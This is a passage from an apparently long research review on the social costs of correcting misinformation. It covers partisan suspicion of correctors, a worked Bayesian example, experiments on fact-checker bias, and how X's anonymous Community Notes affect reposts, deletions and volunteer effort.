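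Half of the 500 people in the first study imagined adopting the other party's position on abortion, immigration or gun control. They predicted how far another member of their own party would exclude, ignore, reject, disrespect or criticise them, and their predictions averaged 3.95 on a scale from 1 to 7. The other half rated how far they would do the same to a member of their party who had made that switch, and their ratings averaged 2.59.

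In the more realistic second study, the researchers paired 278 people with a member of their own party, and each pair chatted online for five minutes to get acquainted. The researchers then told one member of each pair, falsely, that the other had watched a non-partisan video and now agreed with the party's position one point less on a seven-point scale. The other member predicted the partner's reaction. Of the 139 predictors, 110 expected a worse reaction than their partner reported. About 19 per cent expected the partner to ask for someone else to work with on a later task, but only 8 per cent of partners did. Predictors also expected partners to keep more of a ten-cent bonus than they did.

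In a third study, participants wrote an essay in favour of the other party's position, and the researchers followed the 147 people whose own views moved as a result. They too expected more punishment than members of their party said they would impose. Spelman and colleagues think that people exaggerate how disloyal a change of mind will look. In a later study, briefly reflecting on their past loyalty to the party made participants' expectations more accurate, but they still overestimated the punishment.

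A Spencer Pratt supporter who tells other supporters that nobody rigged the count may also fear seeming disloyal, but the experiments give good reason to think this fear would be exaggerated.

But nobody in these studies corrected anyone. The partners only learned that someone else had become slightly less sure of something, which is easier to forgive than being told in public that one has shared a falsehood. The participants were also mostly strangers and reacted in pairs, so the studies don't show how a family or a large group chat would respond. Nor do they cover a Democrat correcting a Republican, or the reverse.

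In a pilot study of 131 partisans who had actually changed their minds in the previous year, those who expected harsher reactions were only somewhat more likely to hide their new views.

### Would people really welcome correction?

People may say they would take a correction well and still resent it when it comes, which could undermine the comparison between expected and reported reactions. Most people like to think they are more reasonable than average, so they may judge others correctly but underestimate how badly they would react themselves. That alone would make the two averages differ. Gurgun and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and their surveys cannot rule it out.

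Spelman and colleagues offer a better test of whether people are as tolerant as they say, because their participants made choices as well as filling in scales. Partners who said they would be tolerant also kept on the person who had changed their mind and shared the bonus fairly generously. But the gap between prediction and reality, relative to the normal spread of answers, was about three times as large on the rating scales as in the division of the bonus. Some of the tolerance people report may therefore be self-flattery, although sharing the bonus generously also cost little, since only ten cents was at stake.

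Reactions to real corrections are mixed. Replies to corrections of vaccine falsehoods on Twitter supported the falsehood slightly more often than they supported the corrector, but more corrections drew only support (13,482) than only opposition (11,893). He and colleagues also found that corrections which drew only opposition tended to contradict the false tweet more explicitly. This fits the idea that people resent blunt contradiction, but the replies could have come from anyone who read the exchange, including people whom nobody had corrected.

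The Bode and Vraga survey does not settle the matter either, because it covered only how people feel about seeing others corrected, and someone can enjoy that but hate being corrected themselves. The objection is probably right about embarrassment, which people admit they would feel. It is weaker as a claim about lasting punishment, since Spelman and colleagues' participants behaved more mildly than predicted and personal attacks on vaccine correctors were rare. A direct test would adapt the paired experiment so that one participant corrects a false story the other has shared, predicts the reaction, and then learns the actual reaction.

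### Reassurance or anonymity

If people fear a penalty that few others would impose, a platform could tell them so. Gurgun and colleagues recommend this method, which health campaigners have long used to reduce heavy drinking by students. Students tend to overestimate how much their peers drink and may drink more to fit in, so campaigners tell them the true figure. Similarly, a platform could tell users that most people think it is acceptable to challenge a false post. The message could appear when someone starts typing a reply and then stops.

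Dixon, Lerner and Bashian (2024), in *Challenges to correcting pluralistic ignorance*, note that correcting a mistaken view of public opinion often fails to make people act. In their survey of 1,000 Republican voters, most supported vaccines, but Republicans on average underestimated that support. It was mainly opponents of vaccination who made this mistake, so a message about the majority would have told many supporters something they already knew. *Rethinking pluralistic ignorance*, on climate action, also says researchers know little about whether correcting such misperceptions changes behaviour.

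A message would have to be modest as well as accurate. If a platform promised a user that friends would be grateful and one of them then stopped calling, the user would have good reason to ignore the next message.

Unlike reassurance, unsigned notes protect their authors from the rare but severe reaction. But they would not help people who stay silent because they lack time or knowledge, and they don't show users that a named person can correct a friend without losing the friendship. Bode and Vraga found that people who had seen others being corrected were slightly less worried about the consequences, though seeing the corrections may not be the cause.

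Nobody seems to have compared the two remedies directly, though a platform could easily do so by showing the message to only some users. If the fear is mostly mistaken, telling people so may help as much as hiding the author. In a family group chat, it may be the only option, because community notes appear only under public posts and everyone in the chat can see who is writing.

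## When a correction is taken for a partisan act

According to Premise 2, part of the social cost of correcting people comes from being taken for a partisan. People do suspect correctors of partisanship, and a reasonable person can suspect even someone whose correction is accurate. The suspicion reduces news organisations' credibility somewhat and can make a correction less persuasive, though it seldom stops the correction from working. Nobody seems to know how much it harms an ordinary person who corrects a friend.

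### Motive, belief and bias

A partisan reading is an observer's inference that someone made a correction to help a political side. It concerns only the corrector's motive, and the observer may be more or less confident of it and may be wrong. It differs from disbelief, which concerns the claim, and from bias, which the corrector has or lacks whatever the observer thinks.

Seeing a correction as partisan is different from disbelieving it. A Spencer Pratt supporter who reads the friend's reply to the Los Angeles screenshot might accept that the Associated Press was still updating its totals, but think the friend only mentioned it out of a wish to see Pratt lose. Another supporter might think the friend was sincere but mistaken. The friend may really have replied out of dislike for Pratt, and the correction would still be accurate.

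People can accept facts from sources whose motives they doubt. In *Perceiving Fact-Checks as Biased but Nevertheless Persuaded*, Chae, Lee and Song ran experiments in South Korea and the United States with fact-checks from partisan news outlets. The fact-checks persuaded readers, but readers' judgments of how biased they were depended on the outlet's political slant. A study that measures only belief would therefore miss some of the damage to the corrector's reputation.

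Observers who suspect a corrector of partisanship are sometimes right. Martel (2024) cites evidence that people in community fact-checking programmes are more likely to flag posts from the other party, and that they judge fact-checks from their own party more favourably. Their verdicts can still be correct, because someone who checks only the other party's posts is biased in choosing what to check but can be right about every post.

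### How a reasonable observer comes to suspect

Observers can't see a corrector's motives, so they infer them from what the corrector does. The following example uses invented numbers to show how.

An observer sees someone correct a political claim. Before taking the correction into account, the observer thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that this person is a partisan of the side the claim hurts. Partisans of that side correct such a claim 90 per cent of the time, whether it is true or false. Honest correctors do so 90 per cent of the time if the claim is false and, by mistake, 10 per cent of the time if it is true.

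One observer, the believer, thinks the claim is 70 per cent likely to be true. To the believer, the chance that an honest person would have corrected the claim is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9, or 0.34, and the chance that a partisan would have done so is 0.9. The believer also assumes that 70 per cent of people are honest and 30 per cent are partisans. Multiplying by these shares gives 0.7 × 0.34 = 0.238 for honest people and 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 for partisans. After seeing the correction, the believer puts the chance that the corrector is a partisan at 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.238), or about 53 per cent.

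Now take a doubter, who thinks the claim only 30 per cent likely to be true. The doubter expects an honest person to correct it with a chance of 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9, or 0.66. The same calculation gives 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.462), or about 37 per cent. The correction also changes what each of them thinks of the claim:

| | Believer | Doubter |
|---|---|---|
| Chance the claim is true, before the correction | 70% | 30% |
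| Chance the claim is true, after it | 47% | 14% |
| Chance the corrector is a partisan, before | 30% | 30% |
| Chance the corrector is a partisan, after | 53% | 37% |

The two observers disagree about the corrector only because they disagreed about the claim. They saw the same correction, began with the same opinion of the corrector and reasoned in the same way. The believer thinks an honest person would probably have left the claim alone, so partisanship becomes the better explanation. The doubter thinks almost anyone would have corrected it, and so learns little from the correction. An observer who was certain that the claim was false would learn nothing about the corrector and stay at 30 per cent.

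The believer has also been partly persuaded, and now thinks the claim is slightly more likely to be false than true. A correction can therefore persuade someone and still make them lose trust in the corrector.

People who believe a claim and people who doubt it tend to be on opposite political sides, because people find claims that help their own side more plausible. In an experiment in *Partisan Fact-Checkers' Warnings Can Effectively Correct Individuals' Misbeliefs About Political Misinformation* (Lee, Seo and colleagues, 2025), conservatives who saw no fact-check rated the accuracy of false headlines that favoured conservatives at 4.71 on a scale from 1 to 7, and that of false headlines that favoured liberals at 2.45. Liberals rated the false headlines that favoured their side at 3.77 and the others at 2.32. An accurate correction of a partisan falsehood therefore looks much more partisan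 to the side the falsehood favoured.

Suspicion also grows if the same person corrects a second claim of the same kind. If each observer considers that claim as likely to be true as the first, the believer's suspicion rises to 75 per cent and the doubter's to 44 per cent.

This reasoning assumes that partisans correct claims without regard to the truth. If they were nearly as careful as honest people, observers could infer very little about motive from a correction. Suspicion can also arise where party plays no role, as when readers distrusted journalists who debunked a brand's cooking hacks.

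### The same reasoning over many corrections

Radkani, Landau-Wells and Saxe (2024), in *How rational inference about authority debunking can curtail, sustain, or spread belief*, built a fuller model of such observers. Their corrector is an authority, such as an election monitor or a public health official, who has to choose between debunking a claim and doing nothing. Observers assume that the authority prefers the action with the higher value of

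total utility = bias × effect on the target + accuracy motive × fit with the truth.

Debunking has an effect of −1 on the target, the side that made the claim, and doing nothing has an effect of 0. The authority's bias ranges from −0.5, if it is hostile to that side, to 0.5, if it favours it. A hostile authority gains from debunking because the product of its negative bias and the negative effect is positive. The accuracy motive ranges from 0 to 1. Fit with the truth is highest when the authority debunks a claim that is certainly false or leaves alone one that is certainly true. When a claim is as likely to be true as false, debunking and silence fit equally well, so the choice depends only on bias.

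Observers in the model assume that the authority usually picks the better option but sometimes errs. They then use Bayes' rule to infer three things from the debunking they saw: how often claims from that side are true, how much the authority cares about accuracy, and how biased it is. Psychologists call this inverse planning.

Radkani and colleagues simulated 243 pairs of groups. In each pair, one group initially thought that claims from one side, such as that an election was stolen, were on average 80 per cent likely to be true, while the other thought they were 20 per cent likely. Both groups had the same opinion of the authority, and both watched it debunk five such claims. The pairs differed in that opinion and in how sure the groups were about the topic.

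In a minority of pairs, the two groups came to agree about the topic. More often they stayed divided, and in many of those cases they also came to disagree about the authority. This happened when both groups were sure of their views on the topic but unsure about the authority. The group that believed the claims kept believing them and decided that the authority was hostile and cared little for accuracy, while the other group concluded that the authority cared a great deal about accuracy. Debunking worked better when the groups were unsure about the topic, when they already thought the authority cared about accuracy, or when they thought it was biased towards the claims it was debunking.

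The damage spread to new subjects. Radkani and colleagues gave each pair a related topic on which both groups began at 50 per cent and were very unsure, and had the same authority debunk five more claims. The groups drifted apart, by about 8 percentage points in the median pair and by up to about 30, because they had learned different things about the authority from the first topic. A friend with a reputation for taking sides on elections may likewise find it harder to correct a rumour about a vaccine. Radkani and colleagues note that authorities who foresee such damage might reasonably avoid debunking, so a partisan reading could be one cause of the silence in premise 1.

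These are simulations, and nobody has yet checked them against people watching an authority debunk claims. The model is based on an earlier one about authorities who punish, and *What people learn from punishment* describes experiments on that version. People with more authoritarian attitudes initially thought an authority was more motivated by justice than other people did, and the difference remained after everyone had seen the same harsh punishment. In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, people who received a claim revised their opinions of both the claim and its source. They rated sources as more reliable when the sources told them what they expected to hear, which a correction does not do for someone who believes the claim.

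### Corrections from the other party

If observers reason like this, a correction should persuade people less when it comes from someone they know to be on the other side. Most experiments find this, but they differ on how much it matters.

The most pessimistic results come from three experiments by Diego Reinero and colleagues, with 1,217 participants. According to Nieman Lab, participants rated how much they believed a tweet containing misinformation, saw a tweet correcting it, and rated the first one again. The correctors were famous politicians in the first experiment, obscure party figures in the second, and ordinary Twitter users in the third, some with names such as "TEAM AOC #2024". Corrections reduced belief by 3.7, 9.3 and 5.9 points respectively on a 100-point scale. About half of participants moved towards the truth, a quarter did not move, and a quarter came to believe the falsehood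 more strongly, which researchers call a backfire. Corrections from the other party were 52 per cent more likely to backfire.

That figure is relative. If 20 in 100 corrections from a person's own side backfired, for example, about 30 in 100 from the other side would. Duke's *Partisan Bias Swamps Fact Checks*, an account by one of the researchers, also reports that the effect of partisanship was five times as powerful as that of corrections. Partisanship here refers to the party of the person who posted the falsehood, not the party of the person correcting it.

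For the famous politicians, the risk of backfire was 93 per cent higher when the corrector and the participant belonged to opposing parties. But the corrector in that experiment always came from the party opposing the politician being corrected, so participants who saw an opponent make a correction also saw their own side corrected. They may have been defending their politician as much as distrusting the critic. The second and third experiments separated these two explanations by using correctors from both parties and neutral ones.

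Some of these backfires may be measurement noise. People who rate the same tweet twice often give slightly different answers, and if the second rating is higher, the correction seems to have made things worse. Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues (2022), in *Backfire effects after correcting misinformation are strongly associated with reliability*, found that apparent backfires are closely tied to how reliably a question measures belief. Chance variation could also produce part of the difference between parties. If a correction from an opponent lowers belief by less on average, the same variation will push more people above their starting point, even though none of them has become defiant. In the model by Radkani and colleagues, corrections never backfire on rational observers unless they think the authority gains something by spreading falsehoods.

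Lee and colleagues tried to provoke suspicion and got much milder results. In April 2024 they recruited 110 liberals and 106 conservatives in the United States, who rated the accuracy of six real and six false political headlines laid out as Facebook posts. About a third of the participants saw the false headlines with warnings from a "Blue Fact-Checker", about a third saw the same warnings from a "Red Fact-Checker", and the rest saw no warnings. Before starting, participants read either that the blue fact-checker leaned liberal and often labelled conservative politicians' statements as false, or that the red one did the reverse. Anyone who misunderstood had to read the description again.

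Participants rated false headlines at 3.31 without a warning, 2.34 when the warning came from a fact-checker on their own side, and 2.31 when it came from the other side. Warnings from the other side did not backfire even on false headlines that flattered participants' own party, where they lowered the average rating from 4.24 to 2.81, about as much as warnings from their own side did.

These readers accepted the fact-checker's verdicts even though they had just learned it was biased. But the experiment had no neutral fact-checker, so it cannot show how much more persuasive the warnings would have been without the label. It could also have missed a modest difference, because each group had 30 to 38 people once Lee and colleagues split them by ideology. The warnings looked professional and linked to related articles, and people may give a biased fact-checker more benefit of the doubt than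 a biased politician or a stranger called "GodGuns&Trump". Lee and colleagues did not ask participants what they thought of the fact-checker afterwards. The experiments by Chae and colleagues suggest that some would have accepted the warning and resented its author.

*Source Matters* (Wang and Feldman, 2025) reports a survey experiment on Twitter corrections, run in the United States in February 2022. Corrections were less effective when the source was from the other political side, especially for Democrats, but no more effective when the source shared the reader's politics. Republicans believed the falsehoods more, whoever the source was. Corrections from Twitter itself were also less persuasive, which is a problem for platforms that want to do their own correcting.

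Wang and Feldman also found that most people paid little attention to where the correction came from. People have to notice a corrector's politics to see the correction as partisan, and on a busy feed many may not. This could explain why party alone had so little effect in the Twitter field experiment in which some correcting accounts had a slight prior tie to the user. When an account had no tie to them, users were no more likely to respond if it shared their politics. Mosleh, one of the researchers, says that a tie raised responses regardless of political alignment, although the results were less clear for accounts on the other side. Follow-up surveys suggested that people feel more obliged to answer someone who follows them, whatever the subject.

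Responding to a correction doesn't mean agreeing with it, but the results are somewhat reassuring for people who correct strangers, since most people who see a stranger's correction will not look up the stranger's politics. Friends, however, usually know how each other vote, so they can see a correction as partisan as soon as it appears.

### What partisan readings cost the corrector

These experiments all tested whether people believed or answered a correction. Premise 2 is about what happens to the person who makes the correction, and the evidence on that is mostly about journalists.

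Ingrid Bachmann and Sebastián Valenzuela found a pattern like the believer's in experiments in Chile, where fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate but lowered their trust in news. Readers may have taken the fact-checks as partisan. But a fact-check also reminds readers that false stories are going around, and that alone could make them more wary of news in general.

Shin (2026), in *Truth-Seeking vs. Balance*, tested the political explanation more directly. She starts from what she calls the truth-balance dilemma. If one party spreads more falsehoods than the other, journalists who follow the truth will correct that party more often and may look biased. If they even out the corrections to protect their credibility, they will mislead people about which party spreads more falsehoods.

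The dilemma exists only if lopsided corrections damage credibility, so Shin first compared whom fact-checkers correct with where the public thinks misinformation comes from. In fact-checking data, journalists had corrected Republicans more often. Community Notes on X lean similarly, according to Indicator. But in national surveys, large parts of the public thought that misinformation came from both parties or mainly from Democrats.

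Two preregistered experiments tested how people judge a news source that corrects one party more than the other. People who blamed both parties for misinformation found a source less credible when it mostly corrected one, even when the imbalance favoured their own side. People who blamed the opposing party found a source that mostly corrected that party as credible as a balanced one, but found a source that mostly corrected their own party less credible.

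Partisan loyalty can't explain the reaction of the people who blamed both parties, because it would have led them to welcome the imbalance that helped their side. They behaved more like the observers in the inference example, who ask what an honest person would have done. Someone who thinks the parties are equally dishonest expects an honest journalist to correct both about equally, so a journalist who corrects one party nine times as often as the other looks partisan. People who think the other party does most of the lying expect that imbalance.

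Shin's results also show that lopsided correcting brings no gain in credibility to offset the loss. Even people who blamed the other party did not find a source more credible for concentrating on it, and no group Shin describes preferred a lopsided source to a balanced one. Balance is therefore the safe choice for a journalist who cares only about credibility, but readers then get a false picture of who is misleading them.

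A friend's standing in a group chat differs from a news source's credibility, but a friend who corrects people also builds up a record, and the other members can see who usually gets corrected. If the friend corrects one side more often because that side posts more rubbish, only the members who agree that it is rubbish will see that as the reason.

### Looking neutral

In the inference example, the quickest way to look neutral is to correct a claim that helps the side one is suspected of supporting. Suppose that partisans correct claims that help their own side only 10 per cent of the time, whether the claims are true or false, and that honest people behave as before. After the first correction, the believer thinks the corrector is 53 per cent likely to be a partisan, and the doubter thinks 37 per cent. The corrector then corrects a claim from the other side, which the believer thinks is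 30 per cent likely to be true and the doubter thinks is 70 per cent likely. Both observers' suspicion falls to about 15 per cent, half of what it was at the start, although they still disagree about both claims.

Letting that second claim pass has the opposite effect. If the believer notices, their suspicion rises from 53 to 75 per cent, as much as it would after another correction of their own side. This is the same imbalance as the lopsided record in Shin's experiments, at the level of a single claim. People therefore judge correctors partly by what they leave uncorrected, which puts a volunteer who has only seen posts from one side at a disadvantage.

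There is some evidence that a correction is more persuasive when the corrector is correcting their own side. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, conservatives rated false headlines that favoured liberals at 2.45 without a warning and 1.73 when a liberal-leaning fact-checker debunked them, a bigger drop than when a conservative-leaning one did. Lee and colleagues suggest that conservatives thought the liberal-leaning fact-checker more objective because it was acting against its own interests. Liberals showed no such effect, perhaps because they already rated false headlines that favoured conservatives so low that the ratings had little room to fall. The earlier research that Lee and colleagues review is also split. One study found that such unlikely sources helped whatever people's politics, and another found that the corrector's party made hardly any difference.

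*The influence of fact checking is disputed* reports two experiments, with 312 and 356 participants, in which people found corrections more credible when the corrections targeted politicians from the other party. People most readily accept corrections that confirm what they already thought of their opponents, and these corrections do the least to show that the corrector is fair.

A corrector could also earn a reputation for accuracy before entering a dispute. In the simulations by Radkani and colleagues, authorities that both groups firmly believed to be accurate and impartial could debunk claims without losing that reputation, so long as the groups were unsure about the topic. Fact-checkers might build such a reputation by covering more than politics. Shin (2024), in *How Does Topical Diversity Affect Source Credibility*, suggests that political coverage may lower trust in fact-checkers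 because it draws attention to the contest between parties. A verdict on a celebrity hoax or a miracle cure gives observers evidence of the fact-checker's accuracy but little evidence of which party it favors.

Being neutral, or being labeled neutral, may not be enough to earn trust. In *Not all fact-checkers are created equal* (2025), people who saw neutral fact-checks used professional fact-checkers more often than people who saw politically biased ones. But they rated ordinary news sources as more credible than fact-checkers of either kind, so people probably distrust fact-checking itself to some degree.

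Ordinary users show neutrality most convincingly by correcting their own side, but doing so also carries the greatest social risk. Duke concludes that corrections from a person's own side work best, but that it is hard to get people to make them. A Pratt supporter who tells other supporters that nobody rigged the count will look honest to nearly everyone, but may lose standing among those supporters. A correction that visibly had the approval of people from both sides would give observers similar evidence of honesty without requiring any one person to publicly break with their side.

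## Unsigned notes written by a crowd

The first half of premise 3, that an unsigned note removes its author's exposure, is mostly true on X. People cannot easily find out who wrote a note correcting their post, so contributors run little risk of losing friends or attracting abuse. But contributors still spend time on notes that usually never appear, the people they correct lose reach and reputation, and journalists who sign their work still do much of the research behind the notes.

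### What an alias hides

If the friend who doubted the Los Angeles screenshot had written a note instead of a reply, and X had displayed it, readers would have seen the text and its source but no name. Anyone who looked for the author would have found only an alias generated by the programme. According to Twitter's *Aliases*, a guide from the Birdwatch period, contributors picked one of five random aliases and could not change it later.

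Twitter wanted contributors to feel comfortable and thought people would judge a note more fairly if they did not know who had written it. It cited research suggesting that people with aliases feel freer to cross party lines or criticise their own side. Twitter's *Challenges* adds that aliases make it harder to identify and harass contributors. Pilot contributors "overwhelmingly voiced a preference" for aliases, and women and Black contributors felt most strongly, according to a company statement quoted in The Verge's *Twitter introduces aliases for contributors to its Birdwatch moderation program*.

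The point about criticising one's own side bears on premise 2. Under an alias, a Pratt supporter could write that nobody rigged the count without losing standing among other supporters. But they would get no credit for honesty, because readers of an unsigned note don't know that the writer is correcting their own side. Evidence that the note is fair has to come from somewhere else, and X relies on its raters for that.

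Contributors write under aliases, but each has a public profile page that lists their past notes and shows how helpful others found their work. Twitter meant this as a form of accountability. X also lets anyone download the programme's data. Twitter's *Download Data* describes three files containing the notes, the ratings and the history of each note's status, with a code in place of each contributor's name. By December 2025 the files held more than 2.2 million notes and about 184 million ratings from some 1.3 million people, according to *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026). The files include notes that X never displayed, which anyone can also browse on the dashboard described in Social Media Lab's *About the NoteTracker Dashboard*.

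Contributors can delete their notes, and Twitter's guide says that later releases will then omit the text. The contributor's code, the time of writing and the note's status history stay in the files. Earlier releases may survive elsewhere, since the Birdwatch Archive, an outside project, set out to save a copy every day.

A determined person could sometimes work out who is behind an alias. When Twitter introduced aliases, it moved notes written under usernames to the new aliases, and warned that anyone who remembered who wrote an old note could infer the alias. Contributors could rule this out only by deleting everything and starting again. Indicator traced the most active contributor to Web3 Antivirus, a cybersecurity startup that automatically posts notes about cryptocurrency scams. Someone who writes only about one town's school board might be just as easy for the neighbours to guess.

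X also knows which account belongs to which alias. A user's data download includes the alias, according to instructions from Princeton University researchers, so anyone who gets into the account could find it.

### What changed when the names disappeared

Twitter's switch to aliases offers a rare test of premise 1 because it removed the fear of exposure for people who were already correcting others. *Unveiling the Impact of Privacy-Preserving Policies in Crowd-based Misinformation Monitoring Program* (Borwankar, Zheng and Kannan, 2024) compared what participants produced before and after the change. After the switch, participants posted more often, and their writing became more neutral, more analytical and less negative, but they did no more fact-checking.

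That last result is awkward for premise 1, because if fear of exposure suppresses corrections, removing the exposure should produce more of them. But the fear may have affected which subjects people chose rather than how many corrections they wrote. According to McGill University's *Should users be moderators?*, which describes the same team's research, contributors with public usernames avoided controversial topics, partly because they feared retaliation, and took on more of them once they had aliases. A programme can therefore produce just as many corrections while avoiding difficult subjects.

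The test probably understates the effect of fear, because everyone in it had already volunteered to write under their own name, and the people most afraid of exposure would not have joined. Some of the effect attributed to aliases may also come from other changes Twitter made at about the same time.

### Which costs an alias removes

An alias is most effective at protecting note writers from losing friends or standing in their own group. A cousin or a political group cannot shun someone over a note without knowing who wrote it. The protection ends if the writer is identified, and a friend who found out might be angrier about the secrecy than about the correction.

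In the survey by Heiss and colleagues, people who reported successful corrections also reported that the relationship had benefited. Contributors who write under an alias give up that benefit, because the person they correct doesn't know whom to thank. Notes also rarely help with a friend's mistake. Miller and colleagues put the effective minimum for display at about ten ratings, which a post seen by forty relatives is unlikely to attract. Aliases therefore mostly protect people who correct strangers and public figures.

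When notes are unsigned, much of the retaliation targets the note instead of its author. The account Shadow of Ezra had no named critic to go after when it asked its Telegram subscribers to vote down a note about Jacqueline Kennedy. Researchers at the Tow Center found at least twenty other cases in which that channel and another, The General, urged subscribers to rate notes on their posts as unhelpful, according to Columbia Journalism Review. X takes away the ability to write notes from people whose notes too often end up rated not helpful, so a large enough campaign could in theory still silence an anonymous author.

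Distrust can also shift from the author to the note, the raters or X, because readers know nothing about the author. Stein and Meyersohn found that people are suspicious of corrections even on subjects as harmless as cooking hacks, and an alias does not make a correction less negative. This suspicion no longer harms the contributor, but the note may still persuade fewer people because of it.

An alias does not protect contributors from disturbing posts. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), a review of research on the programme, raises the possibility that disturbing or sensitive posts could psychologically harm the people who encounter them while writing and rating notes. Contributors have no employer to complain to about this, as a paid moderator might.

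### What the corrected person loses

People whose posts receive a note lose reach, and sometimes delete the post. In *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) tracked 40,078 posts on X between March and June 2023, each of which had at least one proposed note. X displayed a note on 6,757 of them. For each post with a displayed note, the researchers built a synthetic control, a weighted average of posts whose notes X never displayed, with weights chosen to match the post's views, likes, replies and reposts up to the moment the note appeared. They estimated the note's effect as the gap between the post and its control after that moment.

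In the 48 hours after they appeared, notes reduced new reposts by 46.1 per cent, new likes by 44.1 per cent, new replies by 21.9 per cent and new views by 13.5 per cent. Over a post's whole life, they reduced reposts by only 11.6 per cent and views by 5.5 per cent. The two repost figures imply that only about a quarter of a post's reposts would have come after the note. The average corrected post got 1,975 reposts, compared with about 2,234 if it had not been corrected. As a check, Slaughter and colleagues pretended that each note had appeared an hour earlier than it did, and found no effect during that hour.

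*Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2024) used a difference-in-differences design. It matched each post that had a displayed note with a similar post that had none, using characteristics of the author and the post, and compared how much reposting fell in each group. Notes reduced reposts by 62.0 per cent on average over the first twelve hours, with the reduction rising from 38.6 per cent in the first hour to 68.2 per cent by the twelfth.

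The two estimates differ partly because they come from different periods. Chuai and colleagues' data run from October 2022 to June 2024, during which the effect grew from about 25 per cent in the programme's first month to about 70 per cent after 21 months. Slaughter and colleagues collected theirs in the first year, so the lower estimate may reflect a time when readers were less used to notes.

Notes also lead people to delete their own posts. Gao, Zhang and Rui studied this with a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just above and just below a cut-off. X displays a note only if its helpfulness score is at least 0.4. Posts whose notes scored just under 0.4 are likely to resemble those whose notes scored just over it, except that the public can see only the higher-scoring notes. According to the University of Rochester's *The most effective online fact-checkers?*, they analysed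 264,600 posts from the months before and after the 2024 American presidential election and found that users were 32 per cent more likely to delete a post when its note was public.

Chuai and colleagues estimated that notes raised the odds of a post being deleted by 103.4 per cent. Odds compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't, so this isn't quite the same as "twice as likely". In their raw data, authors deleted 17.3 per cent of posts with displayed notes and 9.8 per cent of posts without them, so most posts stayed up even after a note appeared.

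Gao, Zhang and Rui conclude in *Can Crowdchecking Curb Misinformation?* that users delete their posts mainly because they worry about their reputation and feel social pressure. Verified users were especially quick to delete. "Public, consensus-driven corrections raise the reputational cost of leaving misinformation online," Gao said in INFORMS's *Can Crowdchecking Curb Misinformation?*. A note therefore imposes much the same kind of cost on the person corrected as premise 1 describes for the corrector. It may also draw outraged replies, even though the total number of replies falls.

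Most people would think this fairer, since the corrected person posted the falsehood, but it is fair only if the note is right. There is good evidence that notes are accurate on at least one subject. Medical professionals who checked 205 notes about COVID-19 found 98 per cent of them accurate, according to *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025). Someone who disagrees with a note can ask X for additional review but, unlike someone corrected in an ordinary reply, cannot argue with its author.

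Notes also hurt some accounts more than others. They reduced reposts by 73.8 per cent for unverified authors but by 58.9 per cent for verified ones, and they had less effect on accounts with many followers. They don't seem to reform the people who mislead most, either. In *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users*, the quarter of accounts that had been most misleading before a correction wrote 10.2 per cent more posts in the four weeks after it. Losing some reposts on one post apparently matters little to an account that posts constantly.

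### Do readers trust the crowd or the explanation?

If people trusted a note because ordinary users wrote it, hiding the author's name would not reduce their trust. Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs (2024), in *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media*, tested whether people trust notes for this reason. They showed 1,810 Americans, balanced by political leaning, 36 posts, half of them misleading. One group saw the posts alone. A second saw misleading posts with a flag saying expert fact-checkers had found them misleading, and a third saw the same flag attributed to community fact-checkers. The fourth saw real notes from X that explained what was wrong.

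Participants rated how much they trusted each fact-check, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. Notes averaged 0.63, expert flags 0.59 and community flags 0.57. Neither kind of flag gave an explanation, and people trusted the community flags slightly less than the expert flags, so the notes' gain came from the explanation rather than the crowd.

Notes also did more than flags to help people recognise misleading posts. They raised ratings of how misleading those posts were by 13.1 per cent, compared with 9.7 per cent for expert flags and 8.2 per cent for community flags.

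No group in the experiment saw an explanation written by experts, which people might have trusted as much as a note, or more. Neumann, the designer who worked on X's notes, agreed with an interviewer that people trust notes more than expert fact-checks, but this experiment supports only the narrower claim that people trust an explanation more than a bare label. It doesn't test the effect of signatures either, because nobody saw a signed note. The notes had also all won approval from raters with diverse views before the experiment began, so participants saw the programme's best work.

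People's politics still affected their trust. Biden supporters rated notes at 0.68 on average and Trump supporters rated them at 0.58. Across all the fact-checks, people showed less trust when the post favoured their own side. Replacing an expert flag with a note raised trust among Trump supporters by 4.2 points on neutral posts but only 2.3 points on posts that suited their politics. The believer in the earlier inference example would react similarly, even without a visible corrector to suspect.

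### What volunteers still pay

Wasted work is probably the largest remaining burden on contributors. More than 90 per cent of the 1.76 million notes written between January 2021 and March 2025 never reached the public, according to a study by the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas reported in *More than 90% of X's Community Notes are never published* (Chopra, 2025). Some failed because raters did not agree, for reasons discussed in the next section, and thousands received no ratings. The published share of English notes fell from 9.5 per cent in 2023 to 4.9 per cent in early 2025, while the share of Spanish notes rose from 3.6 to 7.1 per cent.

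The most prolific English-language contributor in that study was a bot-like account that flagged cryptocurrency scams, apparently the one that Indicator traced to Web3 Antivirus. X displayed only 3.1 per cent of the account's 43,000 notes. But the account wrote less than 3 per cent of all the notes in the study, so it does little to explain the overall failure rate. Notes written by people have about the same chance of being displayed in newer data. Miller and colleagues found that 10.4 per cent of human-written notes with enough ratings to count were Currently Rated Helpful in June 2026.

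A volunteer who spends twenty minutes finding a source for each note can therefore expect to write about ten notes for every one that the public sees. An ordinary reply appears immediately, whether or not other users agree with it. The friend in the Los Angeles example would have had to choose between a signed reply that everyone in the thread could read and a safe, unsigned note that probably nobody would see.

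Volunteers also get little recognition when a note succeeds, because the better score they earn goes to an alias that nobody can publicly connect with them. One person interviewed by Columbia Journalism Review argued that moderation is work that platforms should pay for.

Successful notes also often arrive late. In Chuai and colleagues' data, the median displayed note appeared 18.1 hours after the post, by which time the post had usually collected most of its reposts. Half of the reposts from the first 36 hours came within about 6 hours. The Digital Democracy Institute reported an average delay of 14 days in 2025, down from more than 100 days in 2022. A small number of notes that took weeks or months to gain approval can raise the average that much, so the median better represents the typical displayed note.

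Professionals are not necessarily faster. Coleman said notes took a median of about five hours in the first days of the Israel-Hamas conflict, while some professional fact-checks of the same claims came out two to four days later. But professionals know their employer will publish the result.

### What the volunteers leave uncovered

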